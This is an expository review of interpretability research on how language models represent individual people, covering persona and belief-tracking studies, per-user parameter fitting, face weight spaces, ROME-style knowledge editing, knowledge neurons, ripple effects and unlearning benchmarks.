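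*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) traces how a large Llama 3 model answers questions about what a character in a short story believes. In each story, two characters each change the contents of a container and may not see what the other does. The model marks each character, container and content by its order in the story. It uses the character and container in the question to find the mark of the right content, then uses that mark to look back and retrieve the word. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further signal lets the model attribute the other character's knowledge to the observer.

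Most of these mechanisms aren't specific to people. Feng and Steinhardt found the same kind of tags in tasks about coloured shapes, and a model could also use order marks for boxes or planets. The step that handles who can see whom is a better candidate for a model of people, because boxes don't learn by observing each other. But this step may be a general way to copy information from one tagged item to another. Testing the model on stories about two security cameras, one of which receives the other's pictures, would help distinguish these possibilities.

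### Where traits are readable and where they matter

Studies that give a model a character to play tend to find the differences fairly late in the network. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (AI, Ethics, and Society conference, 2025), Cintas and colleagues compared several models' activations for text expressing different political, ethical and personality traits. The traits separated clearly only in the last third of the layers. Liberal and conservative views occupied more distinct regions than some ethical positions, such as moral nihilism and utilitarianism.

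*Persona Perspectives* (2026) asked models to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint and examined how they then represented 10,000 common English words. Representations that fitted the viewpoint formed after the halfway point of the network. A viewpoint can change how the model represents words unrelated to the character's name, which is a reason to look for characters beyond one token. One might expect this if a character is a setting for the whole text, an idea compatible with the persona selection model.

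The layers where a trait is clearest may not be the ones that most affect the answer. For legislators, the two sets of layers differed somewhat. The best probes were mainly in the middle layers, while steering worked in the early to middle layers and had almost no effect in later ones.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) found that probes could detect wording associated with men or women from layer 1 of 28 and did best at layer 5. Patching activations between 1,034 pairs of prompts, one layer at a time, changed the model's output probabilities most in layers 0 to 7, so the wording was easiest to detect within the same range of layers where patching had the most influence.

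This is weaker evidence of a location than it may seem. The effect peaked at 6.6 on the study's scale and was still 5.4 at layer 22. Patching an early layer also changes the input to every later one, so a large early effect could mean only that the prompts differed. And a woman can write in a style associated with men, so the results concern the wording rather than what the model infers about the writer.

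*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) more directly compares what a model represents with what it uses. The study covers 169 groups of Americans, each defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30. For pairs of groups, Robbani measured how far apart their real answers to opinion surveys were, and how far apart Mistral-7B's vectors were when a prompt gave the model each identity. If the two sets of distances have a similar order, groups with closer opinions also tend to have closer vectors.

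One attention head in layer 11 had such an arrangement for all six combinations of traits that Robbani tested. Among 1,024 heads, some will do well by chance, and even with pure noise, the best head could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46. After correcting for this, the best heads had correlations of about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for groups defined by race and religion. The arrangement was generally clearer in single heads than in the residual stream.

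The model made little use of this information. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved its predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their distance from the real ones. Robbani also patched all the heads in a layer from one group to another, one layer at a time. The effect was clearest for one of the combinations that the model arranged least accurately. No layer had a reliable effect for the combination it arranged best. A probe on the layer 11 head gave estimates 21–31% closer to the real surveys than the model's own answers, but it recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on any single question.

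Kim and colleagues had steered a chat version of the same model with directions fitted on legislators, so its answers can respond to a representation of politics. But steering can push activations further than changing the identity in the prompt would. Steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, while Robbani's replacement test measures how much the answers change when nobody edits the activations. For the survey questions, that change was very small.

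## Fitting separate parameters for each person

Instead of describing a person in the prompt, researchers can give a network some parameters for that person alone. They take a trained network f, hold its weights θ fixed, and search for a small set of numbers φ(p) that minimises

the total error of f(input; θ, φ(p)) as a prediction of what person p writes or chooses

The network then uses the same θ for everyone and a separate φ(p) for each person. Unlike the traits that probes read from a conversation, φ(p) remains after the conversation ends. If a few numbers per person are enough, the task requires little information about each person. Researchers can also compare the fitted numbers to find out whether people differ along the same directions, as the formula for h(p) requires. A small φ(p) doesn't show this, because ten numbers might be enough for every person even if they refer to ten different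 directions for each.

### A shared shift and a personal shift

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PerFit*, applied this design to language models. They used LaMP, a set of tests built from people's own writing and choices. In one task, the model has to write the title that an author gave a paper, and in another it has to tag films as a particular user would. For each user, the researchers ran Llama 2 7B on the user's queries twice, once alone and once with relevant items from that user's history in front. They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 16, averaged it over the queries, and subtracted:

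v(p) = average with history − average without history

The paper concludes that these difference vectors lie mostly within a few dimensions and share a common direction, which it calls the collective shift. The rest of each vector is the user's personal shift. In the formula, the collective shift would be the average μ, and the personal shift would contain the user's coordinates.

PerFit, the training method based on these findings, doesn't add the measured vectors themselves. It inserts a small trainable step at between one and three middle layers, which changes the stream h to

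h′ = h + Rᵀ(W h + b − R h)

The rows of the matrix R are a few perpendicular directions, so R h gives the position of h along them. The step replaces those positions with new ones, W h + b, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In the first stage, the researchers train two such steps, one after the other, on data from many users. In the second stage, they freeze the first step and give each new user a copy of the second step, which they train further on that user's history alone.

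The main competing method, OPPU, also has a shared stage and a personal one. Its personal stage uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. With the settings in this comparison, LoRA needs about 4.2 million parameters per user. The table gives results for about 100 test users per task (49 for news categories). Word overlap is the share of words in the user's real text that also appear in the model's version.

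| Task | Score | Shared stage alone | OPPU | PerFit | Numbers per user in PerFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News categories | Accuracy | 79.2% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 787,000 |
| Film tags | Accuracy | 46.6% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 66,000 |
| Product ratings | Average error | – | 0.179 | 0.179 | 98,000 |
| Headlines | Word overlap | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.207 | 98,000 |
| Paper titles | Word overlap | – | 0.519 | 0.521 | 66,000 |
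| Rewritten tweets | Word overlap | 0.493 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 262,000 |

PerFit did better than OPPU on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on one. Counting both stages, it used 92.3% fewer parameters on average. The comparison may favour PerFit a little, because the researchers chose its settings for each task from 20 random trials but used the same OPPU settings for every task. One of their checks on other models also seems to contain a copying error, because PerFit's scores for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 match to three decimal places on all eight measures.

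PerFit fits 66,000 numbers to each user, which is a lot for users who have tagged 56 films on average. These numbers include the user's own copy of R, so the personal shifts of two users need not lie along the same directions. The scores show that a small change in a few layers is enough to adapt a model to someone, but the only evidence that users differ along shared directions is the measured difference vectors.

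The results also don't identify a particular place where personal information is stored. When Liu, Yu and colleagues applied the method at a single layer, accuracy on news categories was 80.9% at layer 0 and 81.7% at layer 10, and accuracy on film tags was 59.8% and 63.4% at the same layers. Accuracy declined when they used later layers, and at the last layer the model stopped producing usable answers. As with patching, a large effect at an early layer doesn't show that the model would represent the user there without the method.

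### Testing the two claims

The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on how much of the variation they must explain. For paper titles, 4 dimensions out of 4,096 explain 80% of the variation, 40 explain 90% and 203 explain 95%. For headlines, reaching the same levels takes 34, 167 and 368 dimensions, out of a maximum of 1,543, one per user. For film tags, it takes 1, 3 and 12.

Even these figures probably make the personal part look simpler than it is. Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average vector, so people's positions along every direction average zero. In PerFit's plots, the positions along the first direction average far from zero, so the researchers apparently didn't subtract the average. The collective shift then counts towards the variation explained. If it makes up 75% of the total, for example, the other dimensions need to explain only 5 of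 the remaining 25 points to reach 80%, or a fifth of the differences between users. To reach 95%, which takes about 200 dimensions for paper titles, they have to explain 20 of the 25 points, or four-fifths of the differences.

However, some of those dimensions may have nothing to do with people. The analysis seems to have used the larger group of users, which has only about 1.1 queries per user in the title task. A user's "average" therefore usually comes from a single paper, and the paper's subject may affect the vector as much as its author does. When Liu, Yu and colleagues looked at the ten users farthest from the collective shift, all ten had queries without a usable abstract. Five of these read "An abstract is not available".

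Another objection is that the collective shift may reflect the presence of any profile in the prompt, no matter whom it describes. In the paper-title task, the added history is an earlier abstract with its title, which is also a worked example of the task. To check whether the longer prompt alone caused the shift, the researchers replaced the history with random text of the same length, and the activations moved much less. But random text gives the model nothing to imitate. A better control would put another user's history before the query. If the collective shift stayed the same, it would represent something like the presence of an example to follow.

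Other results in the paper support that reading. Untuned Llama scored 0.030 on headlines, the shared stage raised this to 0.189, and the personal stage added only 0.018. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what kind of headline the task requires. The shared stage also depends on the task. After personal training on tweets, a model scored 0.212 if its shared stage had used headlines and 0.490 if it had used tweets. It hardly mattered which users supplied the shared data, since five random groups led to accuracies between 59.7% and 60.4% on film tags. If the shared stage had learned a description of the average person, it would also be stable across random groups, but it should transfer better between tasks.

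### Faces as points in a space of weights

A similar design can use differences in weights instead of activations. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) started from a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise. They trained about 65,000 copies of it, each on ten synthetic pictures of one face. The prompt "[v] person" then makes a copy produce the face it was trained on, in any setting. Each copy differs from the original only by rank-one changes to some attention matrices. These changes take 99,648 numbers to specify, so the team could treat each face as a point in a space with 99,648 dimensions. They ran principal component analysis on the points and called the resulting space weights2weights.

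To find a direction for an attribute such as a beard, they trained a linear classifier to recognise from the weights alone which copies had bearded faces. They then moved a copy's weights θ along the classifier's direction n:

θ′ = θ + αn

The new copy generated the same person with a beard in every picture. Several edits could be added together, and changing one woman's face did not change the person standing beside her. In a test, 25 participants preferred these edits to those of an earlier weight-editing method in 72% of comparisons, and to asking for the attribute in the prompt in 87%. The team also created a copy by choosing a random position along each principal component, within the range found in the 65,000 copies. This copy generated a consistent face that belonged to nobody in the collection.

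So an average plus shared directions describes these weights well enough to edit and invent faces, but reproducing a particular face takes many more directions. Edits worked best with 1,000. When the team fitted a copy to a photograph using 1,000 directions, the copy didn't generate a consistent person, and they needed about 10,000. Each person then takes about 10,000 numbers, a tenth of the original 99,648, but the directions also have to be stored. Ten thousand directions of 99,648 numbers each come to almost a billion numbers, so this method saves space only for more than about 11,000 people.

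The shared directions are more useful when there is little evidence about a person. Dravid and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how closely generated faces resembled the real ones. Ordinary training scored 0.69 with several pictures of a person, but only 0.43 with a single picture. Restricting the single-picture version to the 10,000 shared directions raised the score to 0.64. However, the method had difficulty with faces whose attributes were rare in the collection, because it replaced them with the closest face it could represent. Both the improvement and this drawback would be expected from partial pooling.

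Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about people. All the copies began as the same network, so a given weight has a comparable role in each, which would not be true of networks trained separately. The collection treats photographs of one person as different people if they look unlike each other, so a point represents an appearance rather than an individual. The method also works for 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to people.

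The most important difference from a language model is that each copy stores only one person. Adding together the changes for two faces produces a blend of the two. A language model has to store Obama and Merkel in the same weights without blending them, so it also needs a way to select the right person, such as the lookup by name that researchers have traced in the early MLP layers.

### Two numbers that generate a network

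Higashi (2026) reduced the personal part much further in *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*. In his first experiment, 81 people each played a two-step and a three-step version of a game. They chose left or right at each step, and after the last step they either received a reward or didn't. Each choice made one of two next steps more likely, and these probabilities changed from time to time.

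One network, the encoder, reads a person's choices in one version and outputs two numbers, z₁ and z₂. A second network, the decoder, turns these into all the weights of a third, which predicts the same person's choices in the other version. The decoder is a single linear layer, so it should have this form:

weights for p = d₀ + z₁(p) d₁ + z₂(p) d₂

This applies the formula for a person to weights, with two shared directions and no remainder. Higashi trained the encoder and decoder on 80 people and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each of the 81. Higashi never gave the system the test person's choices in the version it had to predict.

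It predicted those choices better than a standard four-parameter learning model that Higashi had fitted to the same person's choices in the other version. He also had the generated networks play the game. The rate at which they chose the better option at the last step correlated with their human counterparts' rate at 0.84 to 0.89. For total reward, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.67.

Higashi also ran a control that PerFit lacks, using one person's code to predict another person's choices. The predictions got worse as the distance between the two people's codes increased, so the codes do contain information about individuals. But they are hard to interpret. When he gave the encoder choices from 1,000 simulated players, z₁ and z₂ each depended on both how fast a player learned and how consistently the player took the option that seemed best.

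In a second experiment, 60 people identified noisy handwritten digits under four conditions, which varied in difficulty and in whether speed or accuracy mattered more. Higashi used the same image-processing part of the network for everyone and let only a small decision-making part vary. The networks reproduced some individual patterns of error, including one participant's trouble with the digits 6 and 7.

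The reviewers of Higashi's paper had serious reservations about the first version. One called the problem "conceptually ill-defined", and all three pointed out that the source and target tasks were very similar. Higashi responded by claiming transfer across "task conditions" rather than across tasks. Two reviewers then had no further concerns, and the third said most of their own concerns had been met.

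One reviewer suggested comparing the full system with the same kind of network trained without the personal code, which would predict the average person's choices in the target condition. For the digits, Higashi instead added a network trained only on the test person's choices in the source condition. The full system had learned from other people's choices in the target condition, so some of its advantage may come from learning how people in general respond to that condition. The swapped codes show that the two numbers matter, but not how much they improve on predicting the average person's choices.

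Such a code seems unlikely to work for a different kind of task. According to eLife's summary of *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, a study of how people learn from rewards, parameters fitted to a person show "moderate to little generalizability across tasks". Higashi expects transfer to fail if two tasks use entirely different mental abilities. To continue a person's speeches, a language model would need a much broader description of that person than one that works only within one game.

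### From a possible split to an actual one

In all three experiments, the researchers decided in advance which parameters would belong to each person. Their success shows that a network can work with its parameters divided into shared and personal ones, but not that ordinary training produces such a division. A language model learning from web text has no parameters reserved for individual people, and a sentence about Obama can adjust any of the weights the model also uses for Merkel. Training might still produce a similar division because it improves predictions, but finding out requires looking inside a network whose designers didn't impose one.

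Separate parameters don't guarantee separate effects either. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) argues that adapting a model to a user moves its activations along directions that also represent facts, and that this can lead to false answers. On a set of factual questions, the final-layer activations with and without personalisation were less alike when the personalised answer was false than when it was true. This is only suggestive, since different answers would probably have different activations whatever the cause. PerFit hardly changed its two models' average scores on eight commonsense tests (64.1% to 64.2% and 59.9% to 59.6%), but those tests might not reveal the problem, because most of their questions have little to do with any user's history.

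Two recent papers look for personalisation in existing weights, which bears more directly on what ordinary training produces. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye and colleagues (2026) extract parts of a language model that express particular personas without further training, and conclude that the weights already contain this behaviour. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) scores attention heads by their causal effect on how well the output suits a user, and reports that amplifying the highest-scoring heads improves personalisation. But many people could fit the same persona, and the attention heads belong to a network that all users share. The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B would be more like a set of weights that ordinary training had devoted to one person, but most of the other models tested seem to lack one.

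## Editing and erasing what a network knows about one person

If a network stores its knowledge of Obama in a small set of weights, changing those weights should change its answers about him without changing its answers about Merkel. Researchers have tried this both by rewriting single facts and by erasing all of a network's knowledge of a person. The best-known method for rewriting a fact is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing.

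### An MLP layer as a memory

The neurons in an MLP layer produce a list of activations, k. A matrix W, with the neurons' output vectors as its columns, turns that list into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream:

v = W k

Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory of key and value pairs. A person's key is the pattern of activations at the last token of the name, and the value is what the layer adds there in response. To change a fact, they find the person's key k\*, choose a new value v\*, and update the matrix:

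Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − W k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the new value and the value W currently gives for k\*. The denominator scales the change so that Ŵ k\* equals v\* exactly. The matrix C summarises which neurons tend to be active together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and is used to limit the change's effect on other keys.

A layer with two neurons is enough to see how this works. Suppose the first number in its output is evidence that a person is a lawyer, and the second is evidence that the person is a scientist. Obama's key is (1, 0), Merkel's is (1, 1), and the matrix, with a semicolon between its rows, is

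W = [1 −1; 0 1]

This gives (1, 0) for Obama, a lawyer, and (0, 1) for Merkel, who trained as a scientist. To change Obama's stored profession to scientist, his value has to become (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). His key uses only the first neuron, so the simplest update adds this change to the first column. But Merkel's key uses the first neuron too, so her value would change from (0, 1) to (−1, 2).

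For these two keys, C is [2 1; 1 1], and C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1). Merkel's key has a dot product of zero with (1, −1), so the update doesn't affect her:

Ŵ = [1 −1; 0 1] + [−1 1; 1 −1] = [0 0; 1 0]

Obama and Merkel now both get (0, 1). The layer also stores Margaret Thatcher, who was both a chemist and a barrister, under the key (2, 1). Her value was (1, 1) before the edit and is (0, 2) after it, so the layer no longer records her as a lawyer. No other update that gives Obama and Merkel these values could have avoided this, because her key is the sum of their keys and her value must therefore be the sum of their values. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so it has much more room, but the network's training text may mention more people than the layer has neurons.

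### What one edit changes

To find the key for Pierre Curie, Meng and colleagues placed 50 short random texts before his name, one at a time, and averaged the activations at the name. They then searched for a value that would make the model give "medicine" as his field, with a penalty for changing how it continued "Pierre Curie is a". The search is based only on the effect of the new value and does not locate where the network stored "physics".

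They tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. The first two columns show how often the edited model gave the new false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Same wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects |
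|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

A rank-one change to one weight matrix can change a fact across different wordings of a prompt, with little effect on answers about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer changed the fact just as reliably but made many answers about similar subjects wrong.

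The text that the edited model wrote about Curie is also informative. Before the edit, it had him working on radiation with his wife, Marie. Afterwards, he collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was famous for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had specified only his field, so the colleague and the vaccine presumably came from what the model associates with medical pioneers in general. The physicist Robert Millikan remained an astronomer, which is what the model had wrongly called him before. (These are single samples of text, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts with no basis.)

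ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, its successor, spreads the update over several layers and can change many facts at once. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME's rank-one update to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Yona and colleagues tried rewriting a single fact by adding a small vector at the site of an entity cell, but they present this as exploratory.

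### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. They also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. The edits that generalised best were at the last token of the name, around layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as evidence that they had found where the network stores facts.

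Averages like these can agree even if tracing is no guide to any particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit in this model. The researchers applied ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

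(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 2% to 99% scores 0.99.

Tracing results did little to predict where edits would work. At layer 6, the correlation between how strongly tracing placed a fact there and how well an edit there worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

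This may be partly because the edits were so easy. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored the edits on other wordings and on similar subjects, and again with another dataset and with GPT-2 XL.

They also tried tasks more like tracing: erasing facts instead of replacing them, strengthening facts the model already knew, and training the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the name. Only in this last task, which uses the same corrupted input as tracing, were the tracing results noticeably related to editing success, and even there they explained only about 3% more of the variance. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

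Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose three layers each add 2 units towards "physics" at Curie's name. Editing any one of them to add 10 units towards "medicine" instead will change the answer, because 10 outweighs the 4 units the other two still add towards "physics". They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact. Hase and colleagues still find it surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and freely rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage.

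Another explanation is that the best place to change an answer may not be where the original fact was stored, so tracing the fact may not show where to edit. Some later work skips tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, uses ROME at the layer set by default in a software toolkit.

### Neurons that change with the question

While ROME changes a whole matrix, Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in individual neurons. Their method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer. They reported that two to five "knowledge neurons" were enough to account for a fact.

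Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to English grammar. In BERT, it picked out one neuron for "these" and "those" in every pair of words they tested, and another for "this" and "that" in most pairs. Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, and also "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but isn't itself plural.

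The method for finding knowledge neurons locates a grammatical rule, such as "these" taking a plural noun, as sharply as it locates facts. If a search for the fact that Michelle is Obama's wife turns up three neurons, they could equally belong to a pattern that the network uses for many people. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of which words go together, not knowledge. This is partly a dispute about what to call knowledge, since "Michelle" going with "Obama" is also such a pattern. A more serious problem is that the neurons have little effect on the model's answers. Silencing the ones found for grammar changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between right and wrong grammatical forms. For facts, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time in earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite.

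The neurons also depend on how the question is phrased. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, took facts with several wordings each and searched for knowledge neurons separately for every wording. They scored each fact by

number of neurons found for more than one wording / number found for any wording

Chen and colleagues used three search methods to test whether different wordings of a fact led to the same neurons. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of the facts fell below their threshold for consistency with all three methods, compared with 42% in GPT-2. In their examples, two questions about the position of Suleiman I activated much the same neurons, while two about the position of Christoph Ahlhaus, a German mayor, activated different ones. Even the facts they counted as consistent had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19 in Llama 3, meaning that fewer than one in five of their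 neurons appeared for more than one wording.

Erasing the neurons had correspondingly narrow effects. When Chen and colleagues set the weights for one wording's neurons to zero in Llama 3, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for the rest. Removing the neurons for all the wordings raised the 0.04 to 0.40, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

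Chen and colleagues propose that these neurons are tied to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects the ones relevant to each question. This is compatible with a stable entry for the person, since "Ahlhaus" activates the same neurons when the network processes the name, whichever question follows. Some of the neurons that vary may therefore handle the question, which the network has to do whoever the question is about.

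#### Editing through the relation

ROME normally takes its key from the person's name. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, also edited the same facts through the words for the relation, such as "plays the sport of". They tested the result from both the name side and the relation side. The scores below are for GPT-J.

| Edit made through | Score on the entity test | Score on the relation test |
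|---|---|---|
| The entity | 99.99 | 91.37 |
| The relation | 30.95 | 100.00 |

When Wei and colleagues repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the name, the important sites moved to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. They conclude that the network represents entities and relations separately. If it stored each fact as a single unit, editing the fact through the person's name should have the same effect as editing it through the relation.

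The imbalance roughly fits the steps of recall, in which the network looks up the person at the name and works out elsewhere which fact is being asked for. An edit keyed to "plays the sport of" would then alter something used for every athlete. Wei and colleagues measured only whether edits succeeded and whether they carried over to other wordings, not whether an edit like this also changes the answers about other athletes. They also say little about how the entity and relation tests differ, so the exact figures are hard to interpret.

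### Do a person's facts change together?

If a model is edited to give someone a new brother, it should also name that person as the brother's sibling, and its answer about the person's mother should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a large set of tests on this principle in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what the model should be able to answer after this edit, with ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 for each kind of question.

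| What the test requires | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5% |
| A further fact about the new sibling | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% |
| Reaching Prince by another route | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% |
| Another name for Prince | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | At least 86.8% |
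| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% |

(The figure for other names is the lowest for any of the models and methods. A sixth test, whether Prince keeps his real sister, had too few questions to say much.)

The last row is the most damaging. Cohen and colleagues used only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so the edit spoiled about 62% of the answers it should have left alone. Editing one fact about a person therefore does change others, but the model often gets unrelated facts about that person wrong and mostly fails to update the facts that should follow from the edit.

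The way ROME works probably explains much of this. The model uses the value at Prince's name to answer every question about him, but ROME replaces that value with one chosen to produce a single new answer. The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "Prince is a", which protects his general description but not other facts such as his mother's name. The good result for "Prince Roger Nelson" suggests that the altered entry belongs to the man and not just to one spelling, or at least that his different names have very similar keys.

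Facts about famous people are harder to edit consistently. After ROME edits, GPT-J got the logical consequences right 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% of the time for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. They also read 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 and found that the model kept its old answer in only 27% of them, wrote something wrong or unrelated in 42%, and avoided answering in 31%.

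Another method leaves the weights unchanged and starts the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on Llama and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. The models can evidently apply what they have learned about family relationships to a fact in the prompt, but they do this much less well with a fact that an edit has put into the weights. The reversal curse shows the same contrast for facts that a model learns in training.

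Niu and colleagues found that after ROME changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They count this as a failure, which it is if the aim is to change the model's knowledge. But facts learned from ordinary text can also work in only one direction, a problem called the reversal curse, so a one-directional edit may be stored in much the same way as the original fact. Edits also often fail to carry over to facts that take a second step to infer. In a test by Yao and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, changing Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard should also change the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston. Edits passed tests of this kind about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rewordings.

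An edit may accidentally disturb facts that lie close to the edited one in the network's representation. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations between representations are the main source of unwanted changes. *ChainEdit* (2025) summarises similar findings, including one from a study of the wanted changes that uses the similarity of two facts' gradients (the changes to the weights that training on each would make). In the two-neuron example, Thatcher lost her legal career because her key overlaps with Obama's, even though nothing about her follows from his profession.

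Unlike these edits, further training on some facts about a person can bring out others that the network already stores. Betley and colleagues (December 2025) trained a model on scattered facts about one historical figure, and the model took on the rest of his character.

### Erasing a person

Erasure is a stricter test than editing of whether what a network knows about one person is separate from the rest, because it has to remove everything specific to that person and nothing else. The usual benchmark is *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), which has 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (December 2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for erasure in language models.

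Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model on the remaining authors alone. A perfect erasure would make the two models behave alike. The tests also check what information the model retains about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

None of the methods Maini and colleagues first tried was effective. A common approach runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make correct answers about the chosen authors less likely. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that this approach made models lose a significant amount of their other knowledge and ability. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that when models had to forget 10 or 20 authors, competing methods left them giving mostly nonsense answers about those authors.

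A model that had never read about an author could still give a fluent guess at her birthplace, because it would have learned what kind of answer the question needs and which cities are common. If a model produces gibberish instead, the erasure has also damaged some of the knowledge that the network uses for every author, at least when asked about the erased authors. The shared and personal knowledge may be hard to separate in the weights. It is equally possible that training in reverse is a crude tool, since it rewards any output other than the right answer, without favoring a sensible guess.

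*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* proposes a method that did far better, scoring 0.99 out of 1 for resemblance to the comparison model when there were two authors to forget. It trains a second model to remember those authors and subtracts that model's scores for each possible next word from the original's. The combined system behaves as if it had forgotten them, but the original weights don't change. Good scores on TOFU therefore don't establish that anyone has found and removed a person's part of the network.

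The invented writers in TOFU also differ from real people in how the model learns about them. They appear only in a short round of fine-tuning at the end, in a fixed set of questions and answers. Obama is mentioned throughout the model's training, in millions of different contexts, many of them about somebody else. RWKU, a benchmark by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), uses famous people for this reason. The drawback is that there is no comparison model, since nobody is going to retrain a large language model from scratch without Obama. It is also less clear what a perfect erasure would leave behind. Perhaps the model should still be able to state that Michelle Obama is married and that somebody was president in 2010.

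In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) try to separate memorised material in general, rather than facts about one person, from computation that the network uses widely. They measure how sharply the network's prediction error, averaged over many texts, rises when they move the weights in a given direction. The average error stays nearly flat along a direction used only for Obama's birthday, because few texts depend on it, but should rise steeply along one that helps with every question about a person. When they removed the flat directions, the models recited much less memorised text and got worse at recalling facts, but could still answer questions from a passage in the prompt.

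This is close to the division between person-specific parameters and a shared model of people, and here the researchers looked for it in weights from ordinary training. But the method sorts directions by how widely the network uses them, so it would put Obama's birthday and Merkel's in the same group. Removing the flat directions also made the network worse at arithmetic, which suggests that they contain some specialised skills as well as facts.
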